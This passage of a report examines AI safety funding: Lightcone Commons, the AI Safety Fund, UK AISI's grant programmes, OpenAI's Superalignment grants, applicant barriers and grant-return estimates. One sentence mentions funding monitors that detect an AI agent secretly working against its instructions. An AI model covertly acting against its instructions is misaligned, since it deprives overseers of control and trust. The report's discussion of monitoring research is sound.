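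Habryka's main safeguard is that funders can read the evaluations, watch recorded debates between evaluators, and move their money if the reasoning is bad. According to Lightcone Commons, the fee won't quite match industry salaries at the volumes it expects, but is better than almost anything else in the nonprofit world. Most of the first evaluators had established careers and reputations before the platform existed, and damaging those would hardly be worth a few thousand dollars more.

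Conflicts of interest may be a bigger worry than the fee. The platform lets evaluators recommend any organisation. The first seven evaluators include MIRI's president, one of its co-founders, and Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. In 2025 SFF recommended $1.6 million for MIRI and $1.3 million for Lightcone. A funder who knows the field will recognise these connections and can discount the advice, but one who spends ten hours on the round might not.

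### Whether two to five months is fast

The researcher would have waited two months for an answer if she had applied on 23 August, and five months if she had applied a day later. A commenter on the launch complained that this was slower than other major grantmakers and much slower than startup investors.

Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline, that later applicants would wait about two months on average, and that direct grants would be much faster. He hopes to switch to monthly rounds, perhaps in early 2027, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. He would be surprised if the platform didn't become by far the fastest funder of its size.

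His original instructions to applicants were less encouraging, setting a deadline two months before each round's recommendations. With rounds every three months and applications arriving evenly, applicants would wait three and a half months on average. By mid-November, the instructions in Lightcone Commons' application form no longer gave any dates.

Even three and a half months is shorter than the six to eight months that SFF, the closest match in size, takes for its main round. But it is longer than the six to eight weeks that Manifund gives for the Transformative AI Fund, or the five days BlueDot takes for smaller sums. An organisation with a year of savings can plan around a quarterly round, but the researcher can't leave her job in September if the decision isn't due until January, so she would depend on a direct grant.

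Monthly rounds would help her if the evaluators can keep up. Habryka expects them to spend 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round once they are established, which is seven to ten hours a month. They can skip applications outside their field, which should spare them the overload that Zvi described at SFF. But SFF has traditionally assigned every application to at least one evaluator, whereas an unusual project on Lightcone Commons that no evaluator picks up may get only a star rating from the platform's staff. Its applicant would then get a quick decision based on little thought.

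## Pooled funds run by companies and governments

The researcher's $40,000 library is too small for most funds that companies and governments run. Suppose a university team wants $400,000 for a year-long project that uses her library to measure how well AI models can break into computer systems. Many AI companies and governments could use the results, and since 2023 some of them have put money into shared pools in advance and let one programme choose the projects.

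### How the AI Safety Fund works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The pool totaled more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The four companies contributed, as did Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Forum does not appear to have published how much each gave.

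The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit consultancy that also worked on climate, food and public health, handled the applications for the funders. The institute's launch notice, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), said the fund would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. So the companies probably influenced the fund's topics, even if they didn't formally choose them.

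The AI Safety Fund's request for proposals on cybersecurity, *RFP* (2024), would have suited the university team. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It asked for tests of whether AI models can find new security holes and automate complicated attacks, and for "uplift studies", which compare people who have help from an AI model with people who don't. Projects had to study publicly released versions of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

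Evaluators judged each proposal on eight criteria, including feasibility, ethics and the plan for getting criticism from other researchers. Applicants without a track record could still win funding if their project was well defined, especially if they had named expert advisers. With permission, the fund could show a strong proposal to other philanthropists.

A successful team signed one standard grant agreement, which is much easier than negotiating with eight funders. The fund preferred open-source licences for the results, and anyone who wanted to restrict access had to justify the restriction. Under an open licence, the companies that paid for the work can use it on the same terms as everyone else.

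### More than a year from call to announcement

The AI Safety Fund's second round consisted of three calls for proposals. The calls on cybersecurity and biosecurity opened first, and the *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, opened four weeks later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2023 | The Forum launches the fund, and Meridian expects a call for proposals within a few months |
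| April 2024 | The fund announces a first round, for researchers it had approached itself |
| 18 November 2024 | Calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity open |
| 16 December 2024 | Call on AI agents opens |
| 20 and 31 January 2025 | Proposals are due |
| 12 May 2025 | Meridian announces that it is closing |
| 11 December 2025 | The Forum names 11 grantees |

The university team would have had nine weeks to write its proposal, and the public announcement came almost eleven months later. The grantees must have heard earlier, because they had received their money by December. But the fund gave applicants no decision date, and a researcher on a one-year contract could easily have moved on before the Forum published the list.

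Meridian's closure explains part of the delay. The Meridian Institute (2025) blamed a financial crisis, citing fewer new projects and a poor funding climate for US nonprofits. It laid off most of its staff and planned to finish closing by the end of September. The Forum, which took over the fund, dates the announcement to June, a month later than Meridian's own notice.

But the fund would probably have been slow even with a healthy administrator. By 12 May, the first applicants had already been waiting 16 weeks, and the fund had taken nearly 13 months from its launch to its first open call.

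Unlike the FTX Future Fund, which depended on one fortune, the AI Safety Fund had eight sources of money, but it had only one administrator. When that administrator failed, the grants came late, but the fund did not lose its money. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One product of the fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark by the biosecurity group SecureBio. It measures how well an AI model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. A question might show a photograph of a failed cell culture and ask what the experimenter should change.

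Published papers describe many laboratory methods but contain little about what to do when an experiment fails. People usually learn that in the lab from a more experienced colleague. A model that could replace that colleague would be useful to honest virologists, but it might also remove an obstacle for someone trying to make a biological weapon.

Shared work doesn't always have to be public, as long as the people who need it can get it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a set of 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images. It is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers but not to the public, presumably because published questions could end up in models' training data and make the scores meaningless.

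Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions to evaluate an AI model called Beam. Beam's developers tested it only on the 107 text questions, because the other 172 need images. Human experts answered 21.1 percent of the text questions correctly, and Beam ranked among the best models on the knowledge that the test measures.

The experts' low score shows that the questions are hard, though some may also fall outside an individual virologist's speciality. Scoring higher than the experts doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, because the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers knowledge, not the many physical steps involved. A shared benchmark is also less valuable if one company uses all the questions and another uses only the text, because their scores aren't comparable.

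The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, paid for a laboratory study that tests the real concern more directly. Novices attempt a defined multi-step procedure, some with an AI model's help and others with only the internet. If the first group succeeds more often, the model has given practical help. A study like this costs far more than a set of questions and takes much longer to repeat for each new model, so companies are likely to keep using both.

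The fund also paid Nemesys Insights, a research company, for about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both received grants again in the second round, so 2 of the 11 places went to groups the fund already knew. They may have been the best applicants, since they had already delivered something.

### The British government's programmes

UK AISI's first grants were for systemic safety, which covers research on protecting hospitals, banks and other parts of society that rely on AI. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the budget at £8.5 million. The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for 20 projects at the maximum of £200,000 each.

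According to UK AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants*, applications opened on 15 October 2024 and closed on 26 November. The institute planned to decide by mid-January and start the grants on 5 February. Seven weeks from deadline to decision is quick for a government, especially over Christmas, but ministers had announced the programme at a summit in Seoul in May, five months before applications opened.

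UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes how over 150 outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and UK AISI picked the final 20. Two of Britain's public research funders ran the evaluation. They presumably already had many of the reviewers on file, whereas a new private fund would have to find its own.

In March 2025 UK AISI opened a Challenge Fund for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It promised to assess a short first proposal within two to four weeks. Successful applicants would then spend about two weeks on a full application, with help from the institute's researchers, and get a decision within another four weeks. That adds up to 8 to 10 weeks, close to what Manifund reports for the Transformative AI Fund.

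The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched on 30 July 2025, is much bigger and has many more funders. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with £15 million, and OpenAI, Microsoft and others brought the total to £27 million in February 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 members, including Canadian and Australian government institutes, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

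UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 received grants. Awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000 if the full £27 million went to those projects. One grant went to economists at Yale and MIT for work on the rules and incentives around AI systems.

The 800 applicants first sent a short expression of interest, so only 41 teams wrote a full application that wasn't funded. The AI Safety Fund had far fewer applicants, but about 90 teams wrote full proposals that it didn't fund. If a full application takes three weeks of someone's time, asking all 800 applicants for one would have added more than 40 years of work.

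UK AISI's *How to apply* set an ambitious schedule. It allowed one week to assess expressions of interest, which would mean reading more than 100 a day, including weekends, to get through 800. Funding decisions were due between 5 and 19 November, 8 to 10 weeks after the first deadline. The institute announced the grants in February, as an AI summit in India was ending. Successful teams may have known for months by then, since governments tend to hold good news for summits.

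The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the grants and promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's page listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. A team that had spent the spring preparing for the second round would have had to look elsewhere, even though the coalition had 16 members and £27 million.

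### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* programme was about as large as the AI Safety Fund and much simpler. In partnership with Eric Schmidt, OpenAI offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in the field.

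OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which Northwestern University's *OpenAI* lists as 18 February 2024. Applicants could expect to hear by 17 March, eight months before the AI Safety Fund opened its first public call. Little information is available on how many grants OpenAI made or whether it answered within four weeks.

A single company can act quickly because it doesn't have to consult anybody, but it can also lose interest quickly. The programme belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024 after the team's two leaders left. In 2026 OpenAI supported outside research by joining the coalition that funds the Alignment Project. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the project, which the British government counts as £5.6 million.

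| Programme | Award size | Who makes the final choice | Planned time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | $350,000–$600,000, or up to $500,000 for AI agents | The fund, after a review | None stated |
| UK systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 | UK AISI | About 7 weeks after the deadline |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000–£200,000 | UK AISI | 8–10 weeks after applying |
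| Alignment Project, first round | £50,000–£1 million | The funders, after a panel's review | 8–10 weeks after the deadline |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $100,000–$2 million | OpenAI | Up to 4 weeks after the deadline |

### What a coalition adds and what agreement costs

A coalition can provide things that are hard to buy with a small grant. DIGIT reported that the Alignment Project would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) names Amazon Web Services as the provider. The project can also offer regular advice from the institute's researchers and credits for commercial AI models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their listed price, so both the companies and the grant recipients benefit.

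Credits also reduce the cash a team needs up front, if they are available from the start. The British programmes normally pay monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its progress. A team that spends £450,000 over a year therefore needs to find about £37,500 for the first month, and more if approval of its report is slow. Few people applying on their own could afford that.

The AI Safety Fund only supports work on released models, which anyone can study by paying the normal price, so model access is a limited advantage. A team would still need a separate agreement with a company to find out what its unreleased model can do.

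The audience these funds bring may be worth more to researchers than the money. A benchmark is useful only if people run it, and companies that helped pay for one are likely to hear about it early and have staff who understand it. Similarly, the Challenge Fund tells applicants that their research could inform the institute's own testing of AI models and its policy advice.

The price is the time it takes to get everyone's agreement. Suppose each member takes two weeks on average to approve a list of grants, and is equally likely to reply on any day, however long it has already taken. If the members approve the list one after another, the average total is simply two weeks times the number of members. If they all get the list at once, the programme only has to wait for the slowest. With *n* members, that takes on average:

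2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) weeks

| Members | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 8 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 8 | 16 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| 16 | 32 weeks | 6.8 weeks |

A large coalition needn't be much slower than a small one, as long as no member waits for another to sign first. Disagreement is a bigger risk, because if one member asks for a change and the list goes back to everyone, the programme has to wait for them all to sign again.

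Both coalitions have rules that avoid most of this. The AI Safety Fund's members gave their money to an administrator, so they didn't all have to approve each grant. In the Alignment Project, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and issue its own contract. A slow funder then delays only the projects it funds, though grantees may get different terms. The members still have to agree on the topics and rules before the first call. That may be why the AI Safety Fund took so long to open its first, but neither Meridian nor the Forum has given a detailed explanation.

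### When companies pay for research on their own models

Suppose the university team finds that one company's model is far better at breaking into computers than the company has admitted. That company helped pay for the study and may help pay for the team's next one. Even if nobody censors the team, it might describe the result more gently than it otherwise would, or decide not to compare companies by name.

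The obvious remedy is an independent administrator. According to the AI Safety Fund's calls, the fund was independent of its funders, and critics of those companies could still win grants. But Meridian ran the fund when those calls were issued, and the companies' own industry body, the Forum, now manages it. A copy of the fund's transfer notice presents the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. That connection may well help in choosing useful topics, but it weakens the claim to independence. It's unclear how much of the second round's selection Meridian had finished before the Forum took over.

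Philanthropic co-funders could object if a fund started protecting the companies, and leave if it didn't stop. Their influence depends partly on how much they gave, which isn't public. Some also have ties to the companies, since Schmidt used to run Google and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

A right to publish helps more, because a published finding is hard to hide. The Frontier Model Forum promised in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that results would be publicly available. Dangerous findings are a legitimate exception, but they are also where a company could most easily cite safety to withhold an embarrassing result. For the laboratory study with novices, the Forum left the publication decision to an independent board of biosafety and national security experts. That is a good arrangement, as long as the board doesn't depend on the Forum for other work.

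Outside reviewers can stop a fund from picking a weak proposal because it flatters the companies, but they can do little about proposals that nobody invited. The second round's calls covered serious subjects, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, but not whether companies keep their safety promises. The rule about released models also leaves out the period when a company is already using a new model internally and outsiders know least about it.

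The grants themselves are mildly reassuring, because some could produce results that make some companies' models look bad. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is secretly working against its instructions. The Virology Capabilities Test can also produce such results, though a high score is partly an advertisement for a model's abilities. None of the 11 project titles mentions the companies' own conduct. The Forum hasn't published the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone offered to study it.

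The Alignment Project has more protection from company influence, because a government institute runs it and OpenAI provides only about a fifth of the money. OpenAI told Business Today (2026) that its funding doesn't influence the selection. The timing supports this, since OpenAI joined on the day the institute announced the grants. Still, each funder can use its own criteria, so a company could steer its money away from critics in a later round.

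Governments have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. UK AISI advertises its "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and it would not want to lose that access over one study the companies disliked.

Some conflicts of interest involve advisers rather than companies. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is one of the 60 grantees. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals, so he may have had no part in the decision. The same small group of experts often advises funders and applies for their money, so banning all such connections would exclude many of the best people. It would be more practical for each fund to publish who chose the topics and grantees, and who stayed out of which decisions. Applicants can also protect themselves by checking the grant agreement for clauses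 that let the funder delay or change a paper.

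## Who is kept out: barriers for applicants and donors

The researcher with the $40,000 library knows which funds exist, writes good English and lives somewhere the funds can send money. An equally able person in Bangalore with the same idea, but no contacts in the field, could have trouble at nearly every step.

### Finding a fund and someone to vouch for you

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research and takes open applications for only a few programmes. Anyone it overlooks has to find a smaller fund, and smaller funds often open, close and change their names. *New AI Safety Funding newsletter* reports that several people running projects found it frustrating to keep track of funders and their deadlines. AISafety.com therefore started the newsletter, which comes out about twice a month and draws on a public database of funders. It helps people who already know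 about AISafety.com.

Applicants also need a reference that the fund trusts. BlueDot Impact openly favours people who have taken or taught its courses and active members of the AI safety and biosecurity community. Outsiders can join the first group by taking a course, which requires time, but the criterion is at least public.

Connections can also matter for the work itself. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $17,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to an anonymous researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. Zhang saw it as a plus that the applicant seemed well connected, because he would have worried about someone analysing threats in isolation. He asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion and checked the reasoning with a second expert, rather than relying on the applicant's friends. Any fund can do this for a stranger, though it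 takes longer than reading a reference from someone the managers know.

Well-known applicants still have an advantage when review is public. When grantmaking.ai opened its million-dollar round, a commenter warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first few comments or by familiar names. The organisers had considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others, but decided against it for that round.

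None of these funds appears to publish where its applicants live or how many already knew someone at the fund. Connections clearly help, but no one can tell how many good applicants fail for lack of them.

### The form and the applicant's legal status

The application forms are mostly short. *Lightcone Commons* asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money, and who is involved, along with some logistical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them.

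Legal status is another barrier. Individuals who want money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply, so a researcher must persuade a charity to take her on before she knows whether there will be any money to administer. The fund doesn't advise applicants individually or suggest other funders. Lightcone Commons lets individuals apply without a sponsor and provides the sponsorship itself if it decides that their work counts as charitable. If the work doesn't count, some of its funders can still pay.

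The Long-Term Future Fund used sponsors too. Through a sponsor called Ashgro, it paid $121,575 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. About $71,000 was his stipend, and the rest paid for contractors and other expenses. A research organisation can also act as a sponsor. For example, FAR AI administered $40,000 for two researchers who wanted to turn their blog posts into academic papers.

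Sponsors are useful because a charity has to spend its money on charitable purposes and be able to show that it did. When it pays another charity, the recipient has the same duty and a board to enforce it. When it pays an individual, it has to establish for itself that the money will benefit the public and not just the recipient. This is harder to establish for a company, whose founder might draw a salary from the grant and also own shares that the grant makes more valuable. Charity law also restricts political campaigning, so someone has to decide whether each plan for policy work is allowed. These complications were one reason for the Long-Term Future Fund's closure, and its successor is working on ways to deal with them faster.

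The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires companies to be incorporated and have a bank account, and it normally supports only those in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. It may fund a company elsewhere on stricter terms, such as a firmer commitment to open-source development.

### Countries that funds cannot pay

BlueDot lists 23 countries where it can't send money. Many are at war or under sanctions, but the list also includes India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can support charities anywhere except in countries that the US considers adversaries. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Commons, accepts applications from everywhere but warns that, in his experience, sending money to Russia or India is almost impossible.

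An applicant in India suggested a way around this in the comments on Habryka's announcement, arguing that India's law on foreign contributions makes charitable grants painful but exempts payments from abroad for services that a business ordinarily provides. Lightcone Commons has a company as well as a nonprofit, so the company could perhaps hire an Indian researcher under an ordinary contract. Habryka called this a fair point. He said that most of his experience was with grants and that paying for services might be a lot easier. He promised to look into it and consider relaxing the restriction.

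Neither of them was giving legal advice, and Habryka didn't say the arrangement would work. It would also suit some projects better than others. A funder can plausibly buy finished research from someone who already sells research to foreign clients, but it is harder to see what service a student provides by spending six months learning about AI safety.

### Paying first, paying tax and waiting

Programmes that pay in arrears, like the British government's, shut out most people without savings. BlueDot pays a lump sum instead, but transfer fees and currency exchange costs can reduce the amount the recipient gets. These charges matter more for small grants, since a $30 bank fee takes a tenth of a $300 grant.

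Tax can take a larger share. Many countries treat a grant for living costs as income, and self-employed people also pay for things an employer would usually cover. One Long-Term Future Fund manager thought in 2023 that self-employed people should get 20 to 40 percent more than employees to make up for payroll taxes, health insurance and administration. By that measure, the researcher's $40,000 for six months is worth a salary of $29,000 to $33,000, while industry would pay her $57,500. She should include these costs in her budget before she applies.

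The applicant still has to pay rent while she waits. Her safest option is to keep her job and ask for enough money to leave it. One volunteer with a full-time job told the organisers of grantmaking.ai that $5,000 would make no difference, and asked whether several funders could each promise part of a larger sum. An organiser recommended setting a minimum instead, for example $30,000 for six months, so that the applicant gets either enough to quit or nothing. This protects people who have jobs, but it does little for someone whose fellowship has just ended, who may need a faster, smaller grant to cover the wait.

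### How many applicants get nothing

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4 percent of applications from January 2022 to April 2023. Zhang and colleagues report that it accepted 19.3 percent over the next eleven months. The first rate isn't perfectly consistent with the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, which gives 878 applications and 263 grants for March 2022 to March 2023, or 30 percent. The difference may be because some applicants withdrew or the fund referred them elsewhere.

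Two programmes outside AI safety give a sense of what is normal. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) covers Scott Alexander's grants for projects of all kinds. The European AI Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* covers a €200,000 budget shared by civil-society groups working on AI.

| Programme | Period | Applicants without a grant |
|---|---|---|
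| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022–April 2023 | 63% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | May 2023–March 2024 | 81% (666 of 825) |
| Alignment Project | First round, 2025–26 | About 93% (more than 740 of over 800) |
| ACX Grants | 2025 | 94% (612 of 654) |
| grantmaking.ai | Summer 2026 | 94% (548 of 581) |
| European AI Fund | One open call | 96% (152 of 159) |

Funders sometimes reject good projects. Alexander turned some down because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, had a conflict of interest or ran out of money. The European AI Fund thought it could have supported at least three times as many applicants with a bigger budget. Other applications have nothing to do with the fund's purpose. Excluding desk rejections lowers the Long-Term Future Fund's refusal rates to 50 and 76 percent, so a serious applicant had better odds than the table suggests.

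### When applying costs more than the grants are worth

Every unsuccessful applicant has also spent time on a form. If an application takes *t* hours, an hour is worth *w*, and the fund accepts a fraction *a* of applicants for grants of size *G*, then:

applicants' effort as a share of the money awarded = (*t* × *w*) ÷ (*a* × *G*)

The table sets *w* at $50, so a 15-minute form costs $12.50 and a 40-hour proposal costs $2,000.

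| Grant and acceptance rate | 15-minute form | 40-hour proposal |
|---|---|---|
| $3,200, 20% accepted | 2% | 313% |
| $40,000, 20% accepted | 0.2% | 25% |
| $40,000, 6% accepted | 0.5% | 83% |

In the last row, each applicant spends $2,000 worth of time on a chance worth $2,400. If the acceptance rate fell below 5 percent, the average applicant would do better not to apply. Some people can also find 40 hours more easily than others. A salaried researcher may be able to write during the working day, while someone with two free hours each evening needs nearly three weeks.

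This calculation treats the hours as fixed, but applicants decide how hard to work on a proposal. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modelled that choice. In their model, each researcher has an idea of scientific value *v*. The funder can't observe *v*, so it ranks proposals by their strength, *x*. The researcher chooses *x* to maximise:

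(*v*₀ + *v*) × η(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*)

- η(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins.
- *c*(*v*, *x*) is the value of the research she gives up to write it. A strong proposal takes less work if the idea is good.
- *k* is the fraction of that loss she recovers because writing sharpens her thinking.
- *v*₀ is what she gains personally from winning, such as prestige or a promotion.

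Suppose reviewers rank proposals perfectly. The winners then have to write proposals so strong that matching them would take the best of the other researchers as much effort as winning is worth. When a fund makes many grants, that researcher has a fairly weak project and gives up early. When it makes few, her project is nearly as good as the winners', so she would put in effort worth almost as much as the project to win, and the winners have to work hard enough to deter her.

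Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with assumed values. With those values and perfect reviewers, their formulas give the results below. The last column assumes that winning also brings personal benefits worth a quarter as much as the best possible project.

| Share of researchers funded | Research lost to writing, compared with research funded | The same, with personal benefits |
|---|---|---|
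| 45% | 58% | 87% |
| 15% | 78% | 105% |
| 1% | 95% | 120% |

If losses exceed 100 percent of the value of the funded research, the competition prevents more research than it funds. The model's inputs don't come from data, so the exact percentages mean little, but losses approach the full value of the research whenever a fund with perfect reviewers makes very few awards. Real reviewers make mistakes, which reduces the waste because applicants gain less from polishing a proposal when the ranking is partly luck. The model also assumes that applicants know their odds from experience, but hardly any do in a fund's first round.

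Under the model, shortening a form may not save applicants time. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of one of its applications, and researchers then spent longer on them. Their effort depended on the value of the grant and the number of awards, so they put more work into each page. BlueDot's form probably does take 15 minutes, since few people would spend a week competing for $3,200. If BlueDot offered $40,000 to 6 percent of applicants through the same form, some of them would probably spend weeks on it.

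### Applications written by machines

Funds that choose between written proposals rely on good ideas being easier to write up well than bad ones. Chatbots make this less true, because they can produce a fluent, well-organised plan for almost any idea in a few minutes. Reviewers then learn less from how well a proposal is written, and they have more proposals to read.

Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators a score from Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It also gives them AI tools to help them read. Habryka's announcement doesn't mention a score that triggers automatic rejection. Having no such cutoff seems wise, because an applicant whose first language is Hindi may have had good ideas and used a chatbot only for the English.

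One grantmaker, answering applicants' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, preferred applications that people had written themselves, because it was hard to tell whether AI had only helped an applicant express their reasoning or had done the reasoning too. This matters because the decision to fund someone depends partly on their abilities. The grantmaker also talks to applicants and looks at their earlier work. Both are good checks, but if funds come to rely less on written applications and more on references, people without connections will find it even harder to get funding.

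### What keeps donors out

Donors also have to find projects, and most of the useful information is private. According to *We're building Grantmaking.ai*, a new donor often can't tell whether an organisation still needs money without emailing it, and experienced grantmakers mostly share their opinions in private conversations. Grantmaking.ai is mainly for people with between $100,000 and more than $10 million to give.

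Lightcone Commons is meant for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. It has no strict entry rules, but Habryka holds a call with each new funder and wants a substantial chance that they will give $50,000 or more in the coming round. Funders also spend time deciding where to give, and the cost of that time is a larger share of a smaller gift. If their time is worth $100 an hour, ten hours spent choosing evaluators cost 2 percent of a $50,000 gift, on top of the platform's fees, and 50 hours spent choosing projects directly cost 10 percent. For a $5 million gift, the same 50 hours cost 0.1 percent.

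EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund to donors of all sizes, so someone with $500 can give to it. But they have little information to judge it by until Giving What We Can evaluates it.

Published grant records can have large gaps. In the eleven months to March 2024, 25 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked to be anonymous in its public reports and another 13 asked to be left out altogether, and together they received about a quarter of the money. Some had good reasons, such as work on dangerous biology. Zhang suspected that others just found it annoying to have a public funder, and he had become slightly less willing to make anonymous grants.

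### Ways to let more people in

Shared applications, like those Lightcone Commons imported from other funds, are the easiest improvement because applicants don't have to write the same answers twice. But sharing can lead funders to reject the same projects. If five funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of accepting a project, the project has a 67 percent chance of at least one acceptance. If all five rely on the same review, the chance stays at 20 percent. Funders should therefore share the facts in an application freely, but keep their verdicts private at least until each has formed its own.

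Open calls reach people funders wouldn't have thought to approach. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be projects it wouldn't have known to look for. But if a call attracts ten times as many applicants with no more money to give out, most of them will be rejected. A short first stage, like the Alignment Project's, can save applicants work, but it doesn't always. Part of the US National Science Foundation tried a two-stage process in 2012 and abandoned it after the total workload barely fell.

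A partial lottery would reduce the waste more directly. The fund screens out weak proposals and draws the winners at random from the rest, so applicants only have to be good enough to enter the draw. Suppose a fund can pay for 15 percent of researchers, with the same assumed values as before. The table shows the value of each grant on a scale where the best possible project is worth 1.

| | Research funded | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
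|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw from the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The lottery funds weaker projects on average but is still more efficient overall, because people waste less time competing. Gross and Bergstrom note that New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have used partial lotteries for riskier research, but they knew of no data comparing the efficiency of these lotteries with that of ordinary competitions. A lottery may also reduce bias. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports this association in a German funding line, along with lower estimated costs, but the lottery may not have been the cause.

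None of the AI safety funds described here appears to use a lottery. A lottery would suit small, harmless requests from people the fund doesn't know, where reviewers have little evidence and tend to rely on reputation. It would be a bad way to choose among projects that could do serious harm, unless someone had first carefully checked each one.

Giving rejected applicants feedback takes less time than it seems. Spending ten minutes on each of the 548 unsuccessful applicants to grantmaking.ai would have taken about 91 hours, a little over two weeks of one person's time. Much of the benefit would come from a single sentence telling the applicant whether the fund disliked the project, couldn't assess it or ran out of money. Applicants now get the same standard rejection email whether they just missed the bar and should try again soon, or have a basic flaw in their plan that they should fix first.

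## What small AI safety grants have produced, compared with large ones

Excluding good applicants matters only if small grants achieve something. Funders report many successes, but individual examples can't show whether a dollar does more good in a small grant or a large one.

A fair comparison would cover every grant from a given period, including those whose recipients were never heard from again. It would also need a measure of success other than later fundraising. If the researcher later wins $1 million from a foundation for her $40,000 library, that shows the foundation liked it, but it is also another $1 million spent. A better measure would be how many teams use the library and what they find with it. Finally, the comparison would need an estimate of what would have happened without the grant. If the researcher would have finished the library in her evenings by next spring, the $40,000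 only made it available a few months sooner.

Large funders often choose groups that have already proved themselves on small grants, so part of a large grantee's success is due to whoever funded its first months. This further complicates the comparison, and no published study of AI safety grants appears to account for all of these complications.

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's strongest example is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It began as a six-month project, and four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023. SFF added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new nonprofit, Resolution. Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient was announced in the second week of July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution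 lands $160M commitment* (2026).

In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Timaeus is a startup and its donors are investors. The calculation goes like this:

- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
- Manifund credits it with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
- $32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53.
- $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million.

That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting up to then. The calculation treats all donations in one year as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary equity every year.

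The 20 percent is a guess and may be low. Of the seven founders Resolution named, four came from Timaeus and three from UK AISI, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who leads the new organisation. Manifund thought roughly half the founding team came from Timaeus, but used a lower figure in case Irving deserved much of the credit.

Other choices make the return look bigger. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs, so only $108 million is firm. Manifund also ignores dilution, which is the reduction in earlier investors' share of a startup when it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, a donor from 2023 would have kept 0.8³, or 51 percent, of their original stake.

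| Version of the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's | 53x | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets half the credit | 133x | $19.1M |
| Only the firm $108M counts | 36x | $5.15M |
| With dilution of 20% a year | 27x | $3.9M |
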